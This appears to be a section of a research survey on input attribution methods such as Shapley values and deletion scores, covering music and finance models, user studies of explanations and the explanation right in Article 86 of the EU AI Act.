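Most of these experiments used classifiers from 2022 or earlier, and there is little evidence about newer music models. Some recent work on tagging avoids the need for attribution. *Semantic-Aware Interpretable Multimodal Music Auto-Tagging* (2025) argues that explaining an opaque model afterwards can mislead, and instead predicts tags from understandable features of the audio and lyrics. *Constructing Composite Features for Interpretable Music-Tagging* (2026) searches for readable formulas that combine several features. These formulas improved accuracy on two datasets and show explicitly how the features interact.

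*Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (Morais and Fuentes, 2025) uses Shapley values to compare how much the recording and the question influence a model's answers about music. The audio's share is the sum of the absolute scores for the recording divided by the sum for both inputs. On multiple-choice questions, this share was 21% to 23% in Qwen-Audio and 47% to 50% in MU-LLaMA, but Qwen-Audio was more accurate (44% to 47% correct, compared with 30% to 32%).

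A model can reach a share near 50% without making good use of the recording. The researchers divided each recording into as many segments as the question had tokens, so even random scores would give about 50%. In MU-LLaMA, high scores were scattered throughout the recording. In Qwen-Audio, positive scores often fell on the right moment, such as the sound of a bell when the answer was "bell". That observation comes from only 13 questions about sounds with a clear location. Morais and Fuentes also note that a language model can often rule out two of the four answers without the audio. When Qwen-Audio described recordings instead of answering questions, the audio's share apparently rose to 73%, although the paper prints the figure as "0.73%".

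In work on music generators, "attribution" often means identifying which training recordings influenced a generated piece. *TrueMuse* (2026) and *ARIA* (2026) study this question, which matters for crediting musicians. Input attribution would instead score the words of the prompt, or parts of a recording supplied with it, while leaving the trained model unchanged. A high score for "jazz" would show that the word affected the result, but not which jazz recordings the model had learned from.

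## Choosing the simplification for the purpose

In the "not good" example, the word "good" has received scores of +3, −1 and +1. All three are exact, and each answers a different question:

| Question about "good" | Comparison | Answer | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the word contribute by itself? | "good" against the empty text | +3 | scoring alone |
| What changes if someone deletes it? | "not good" against "not" | −1 | deletion |
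| What is its share of the phrase's total? | average over both orders | +1 | Shapley value |

An editor deciding whether to cut the word needs its deletion score of −1, because the Shapley value of +1 has the wrong sign for that decision. Someone dividing the total of −2 between the two words can't use the deletion scores, because they add up to −6. The first two questions each have only one answer, but the third, how to divide the total, also requires a rule for splitting the interaction, and an equal split is only one such rule.

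Yeh and colleagues' infidelity measure, which Sarpong and Commey describe, quantifies how poorly a method suits a question. The user lists the changes that matter, predicts the effect of each one from the scores, and averages the squared errors. If the changes are deletions of one word from "not good", the deletion scores have an error of 0 and the Shapley values an error of 4. If the only change is removing the whole phrase, the deletion scores have an error of 16 and the Shapley values an error of 0.

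### The three uses in InDeep

InDeep, a Dutch research project on models of text, speech and music, distinguishes three uses of interpretability techniques. Justification gives users meaningful feedback, for example when they search legal or medical documents. Augmentation uses knowledge from outside deep learning to improve a model, for example in music recommendation. Interaction lets users influence the system, for example by adapting a speech recogniser to their accent.

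These uses require different things from an attribution. A lawyer may only want to see which passage made the system retrieve a document. A speaker whose accent causes errors needs to know which sounds the recogniser got wrong and then a way to change the model, which no attribution provides.

Radboud University's project summary, *InDeep*, gives the project's central question as which kinds of application need which analysis techniques. The project runs until August 2027, according to VU Amsterdam, and the universities' descriptions give aims and examples rather than results. Jonathan Kamp, whose doctoral research is part of the project, compared six methods in work with Beinborn and Fokkens and found agreement only slightly above chance. That is a good reason to choose a method before seeing its scores, but it doesn't show which methods suit which of the three uses.

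### Five purposes

The next table divides these uses more finely and adds research on language and sound:

| Purpose | Question | Altered inputs that matter | Baseline | Input parts | Suitable method | Check that could show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justify a decision | Which facts led to this outcome and not the other? | the same file with some facts replaced | a stated comparison case | facts the person can dispute | exact Shapley values | replace the stated reasons and rerun |
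| Find a spurious cue | Does the output depend on something irrelevant? | the input with and without the cue | the same input without the cue | the whole cue as one part | a cheap method to suggest cues, then deletion | plant a known cue and see if the method finds it |
| Advise a change | What would happen if this changed? | changes the person can make | the present input | things the person controls | rerunning the model | run all the advised changes together |
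| Correct a model | What causes this kind of error? | cases where the suspected cue misleads | neutral text or sound | cues or internal components | contrastive scores, then a training penalty | accuracy on new misleading cases |
| Study language or sound | Which parts does the model combine? | realistic replacements | another valid word or sound | words, speech sounds, frequency bands | interaction scores over many examples | a network trained on a known rule |

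**Justifying a decision.** If either of two missed payments would have been enough for a refusal, deleting one at a time gives both a score of zero, whereas the Shapley value divides the effect between them. Sampling error is less acceptable here than in research, because a person who asks twice should get the same reasons both times. Grouping the file into ten facts avoids sampling error, since 1,024 runs then cover every combination.

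The baseline determines how large a difference the attribution has to explain. Suppose an applicant scores 45 and the pass mark is 50. If the baseline is an average applicant who scores 60, the attribution has to explain a difference of 15 points. If the baseline is an applicant who only just passes, it has to explain a difference of 5 points. The second explanation is closer to what a refused applicant wants to know.

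An attribution used to find a spurious cue only has to suggest where to look, so a rough method can be good enough. In the audioLIME experiment, drums scored highest when a classifier mistook pianos for guitars. Stronger evidence that the classifier relied on the drums was its accuracy of 12.6% once they accompanied the other instrument. A low score does not rule out a cue, because effects can cancel and a second copy of the cue can hide the effect of deleting the first.

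To test the attribution method itself, Sarpong and Commey recommend a procedure by Bastings and colleagues. The researcher adds a known shortcut to the training texts, such as a word that always appears with one label, and confirms that the trained model uses it. The researcher then checks whether the attribution method ranks the shortcut near the top. A method that finds a planted word may still miss subtler cues, such as a recording's background noise.

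**Advising a change.** Sarpong and Commey report that published applied papers have claimed that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. No standard method supports this claim without strong further assumptions. Bilodeau and colleagues also found that Shapley values and Integrated Gradients predicted the effects of small changes about as well as guessing. Rerunning the model with the proposed change takes less computation and measures the effect directly. If several changes are advised, they also need to be tested together, because their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

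A correct prediction of the model's output can still be bad advice. Deleting the word "lawsuit" from a company's annual report might lower a model's estimate of the company's risk, but the company would still face the lawsuit.

**Correcting a model.** Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez added a training penalty for steep slopes at inputs that people have marked as irrelevant. Rieger and colleagues based a similar penalty on Contextual Decomposition, which let them penalise interactions too. Sarpong and Commey cite both as evidence that an attribution can guide a model away from known bad cues.

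After a network has been trained not to rely on a cue, low attribution to that cue is weak evidence that the training worked. The network could satisfy a slope penalty by saturating, which flattens the slope but leaves the output dependent on the cue. Accuracy on cases where the cue points to the wrong answer is a better test.

A linguist using a model to study language or sound usually wants to know which words or sounds the model combines, and one number per word can't show that. Realistic replacements suit this purpose better than a zero embedding, since they recovered the known rule far better in the bracket experiments. Any finding also needs repeating on separately trained models, because a pattern found in one network may be specific to that network. For example, maps of a speaker's gender varied widely across nine versions of one speech model.

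### Requirements from finance

Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, start from what a financial analyst would expect of an explanation and check whether Shapley values comply. They use phrases as input parts and a neutral sentence as the baseline. Their main requirements are:

- A phrase that raises the score in every context must not get a negative attribution.
- If one phrase always raises the score more than another in the same position, it must get at least as high an attribution.
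- If one phrase always matters more than a different phrase in the same text, its attribution must be at least as high.
- If a phrase always has a larger effect in one model than in another, its attribution must be at least as high in the first.

Shapley values provably meet all four conditions. In FinBERT, a language model that rates the sentiment of financial text, "strong" scored 0.95 in a sentence about earnings, and "stable" scored 0.57 in the same position. Shapley values do not support comparing different phrases across different models, such as "gross margin" for Amazon with "earnings" for Tesla.

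The four requirements are sensible, but deletion scores meet them too, not only Shapley values. Each requirement assumes something about every context, and the full text is one of them. The first requirement doesn't apply to "good" in "not good", because the word raises the score in one context and lowers it in the other. Completeness is the better reason for choosing Shapley values here, since a risk manager who divides up a total wants the shares to add up to it.

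One of their examples uses BART-Large-MNLI, a general language model, to sort companies into sectors:

| Description of the company | Probability of "finance" |
|---|---|
| a leading marketplace | 0.16 |
| a leading AI marketplace | 0.03 |
| a leading lending marketplace | 0.82 |
| a leading AI lending marketplace | 0.33 |

"Lending" contributes +0.66 by itself and +0.30 when measured by deletion. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, +0.48. All three values are positive this time, so an analyst who only wants the direction of the effect can use any of them.

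Attribution also helped diagnose an error. The same model gave a quantitative investment firm a 64% probability of being a technology company and only 14% of being in finance. The phrase "artificial intelligence and machine learning" added 0.50 towards technology, while "quantitative investment management" added only 0.11 towards finance. Chen and Guo conclude that the model may need further training on financial text. The scores make that plausible, but confirming it would require retraining the model.

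In their largest experiment, they asked ChatGPT-5.2 to rate the risk described in companies' annual reports from 0 to 10, and divided each rating among the report's risk headings. They used an empty text as the baseline to show where the total came from, and the previous year's report to show what had changed. Silicon Valley Bank's report for 2022, the year before it collapsed, scored 10.0, of which 4.04 went to credit risks and 2.75 to market and liquidity risks.

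Chen and Guo see this as a success, but Wells Fargo's report for 2024 also scored 10.0, the top of the scale. Dividing the rating more carefully can't make it distinguish the two banks. Chen and Guo also attribute the collapse largely to rising interest rates and a lack of liquidity, yet credit risks received the larger share of the rating. The model is much newer than the collapse, so it may have identified the bank and drawn on training data about what happened to it. The narrow confidence intervals they report, from an average of 30 runs, reflect how stable the answers are, not whether they are right.

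### Do attributions help people?

A faithful explanation can still be useless to its reader. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that researchers evaluate explanations mostly with computational measures and less often with user studies. Recent user studies are mostly discouraging, although several tested explanations other than attributions.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments in which an AI system helped people to classify texts. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Some saw similar reviews, some saw words highlighted by LIME, and some saw words highlighted at random. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged sentiment. The reanalysis estimated how much each explanation could improve human judgement if people used it perfectly. It found moderate potential for deceptive reviews and, with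 one exception, almost none for sentiment, which makes sense because most people can already tell whether a review is positive. Researchers who made this estimate before the sentiment experiment would have predicted that the explanations would not help.

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judged whether a tutor had praised a student appropriately. They did somewhat better with AI explanations, particularly when these combined highlighted text with written reasons. But in most conditions, people working with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone, which scored 0.8.

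*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separated the effect of the explanation from the effect of the answer:

| What participants had seen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| only the question | 37.0% |
| the AI's answer as well | 49.8% |
| the AI's answer and an explanation | 48.8% |

Participants became more confident over the three stages, but the explanation did not make them more accurate. They had learned that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so most would probably have done better by copying it. Judging from the published test statistics, there were about 27 participants, too few to rule out a small benefit. The figures also combine several kinds of explanation.

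Explanations can also increase trust without improving judgement. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by a language model. People relied more on the AI's predictions but were no more accurate on average, and fewer outperformed the AI when the explanations were persuasive. The paper also cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations based on features or rules often help no more than the AI's prediction alone.

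Most of these experiments measured whether people reached the right answer, but an attribution describes the model, not the world. A fairer test is whether people can predict what the model will do. The students in Yin and Neubig's study took such a test, and even contrastive attributions helped them only slightly. Developers who look for faults in a model and can follow up an attribution with an experiment may well benefit more, but none of these studies tested them.

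### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

People affected by a decision can have a legal right to an explanation. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes credit scoring. According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 excludes the critical infrastructure systems in point 2 of the annex.

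The person can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quotes Article 86. Unlike the rule on automated decisions in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, this right is not limited to decisions made solely by a machine. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation. If the employee does more than rubber-stamp the recommendation, the GDPR rule does not apply, but Article 86 can.

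Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III do not apply to systems in Annex III until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which was not postponed, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) gives the same date for another rule in that chapter, the duty to investigate serious incidents. This is consistent with *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, in which the law firm Steptoe writes that the changes leave other application dates unchanged.

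Article 6(2), which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is in a postponed section, so an organisation could argue that no such system is legally high-risk until December 2027. A person seeking an explanation could reply that lawmakers chose not to postpone Article 86, which refers to the annex directly. The second argument seems stronger, though the dates alone don't settle the question. An organisation that waits until 2027 to prepare explanations is taking a risk.

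An attribution alone can't satisfy the article, because it can't explain the AI system's role in the procedure, which depends on who saw the output, what threshold they used and whether they could overrule it. It could help identify the main elements of the decision if the input parts are facts that the person recognises. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, citing Edwards and Veale, argues that even an accurate attribution isn't meaningful if the person can't use it to contest or correct the decision. A person can't do that with "Income: −0.31", but they could find a mistake in "we recorded your income as €18,000".

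A list of influential facts also doesn't show that the decision was justified. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which discusses credit scoring, observes that courts generally don't ask for a detailed account of how a result came about. A lender may therefore have to justify its use of a fact, and an attribution can't provide that justification.

Günther and colleagues doubt that explanations without guarantees can meet legal duties, and they name Article 86 in particular. Their objection is strongest when a person wants to know what would happen with a different income. It is weaker when the person asks which recorded facts counted in this decision, because the organisation can check that by rerunning the model with those facts replaced.

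Correlated facts cause a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are correlated, a ranking from a single model fails the Act's transparency requirement in Article 13, because retraining can change which feature comes first. This is the paper's own interpretation, and Article 13 is among the postponed rules. For Article 86, one can answer that the explanation should describe the particular model that made the decision. It would still be honest to disclose that two facts are nearly interchangeable when they are.

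Organisations may also lack the records they need to compute an attribution after a complaint. They need the exact input and model version, and the results of any document searches or calls to other software that the system made. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* points out that the Act sets no minimum content for the logs of credit-scoring systems, and that the duty to keep logs starts only in December 2027 and then requires keeping them for at least six months.

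A carefully checked attribution could therefore support one part of an Article 86 explanation. The organisation would still have to describe the procedure and give the facts in a form the person can challenge.

### What to report with an attribution

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for any study that reports attributions. The table applies it to the score of +0.48 for "lending" in Chen and Guo's example:

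| Item | Entry for "lending" |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | BART-Large-MNLI, probability of "finance" |
| 2. Input parts and display | the words "AI" and "lending", with signed scores |
| 3. Baseline | the sentence without either word |
| 4. Meaning of absence | the word is missing from the sentence |
| 5. Path or combinations | all four combinations of the two words |
| 6. Properties satisfied | completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity |
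| 7. Approximation and randomness | no sampling, results rounded to two decimals |
| 8. Sanity check | whether the scores change when the model's weights are random |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | error in predicting deletions, and change in the scores after a slight rewording |
| 10. Known failure modes | the effect ranges from +0.30 to +0.66 depending on "AI" |

The eighth item comes from Adebayo and colleagues, who proposed two sanity checks. One replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, and the other trains the model on shuffled labels. In both cases the attribution should change, because the model lacks what the original had learned. Guided backpropagation, an image method, failed both checks. A method can pass and still be useless, so the checks can only rule methods out.

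For the ninth item, the choice of measure matters. Sarpong and Commey cite Tomsett and colleagues, who found that popular measures of faithfulness often rank methods differently. They recommend using several measures and reporting where the results disagree. A user with a definite purpose can do better by giving most weight to the measure that alters inputs in the way that purpose requires.

The checklist also helps when two methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output and score the same parts, then comparing their baselines and how they treat absent parts, and then measuring each method's approximation error. Only a difference that remains after these steps counts as a real disagreement about the model.

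The list also needs a separate entry for the purpose, because a reader could misuse the +0.48 even if every entry in the table were correct. If the reader wants to know how far the probability of "finance" would fall without the word "lending", the answer is 0.30, not 0.48.
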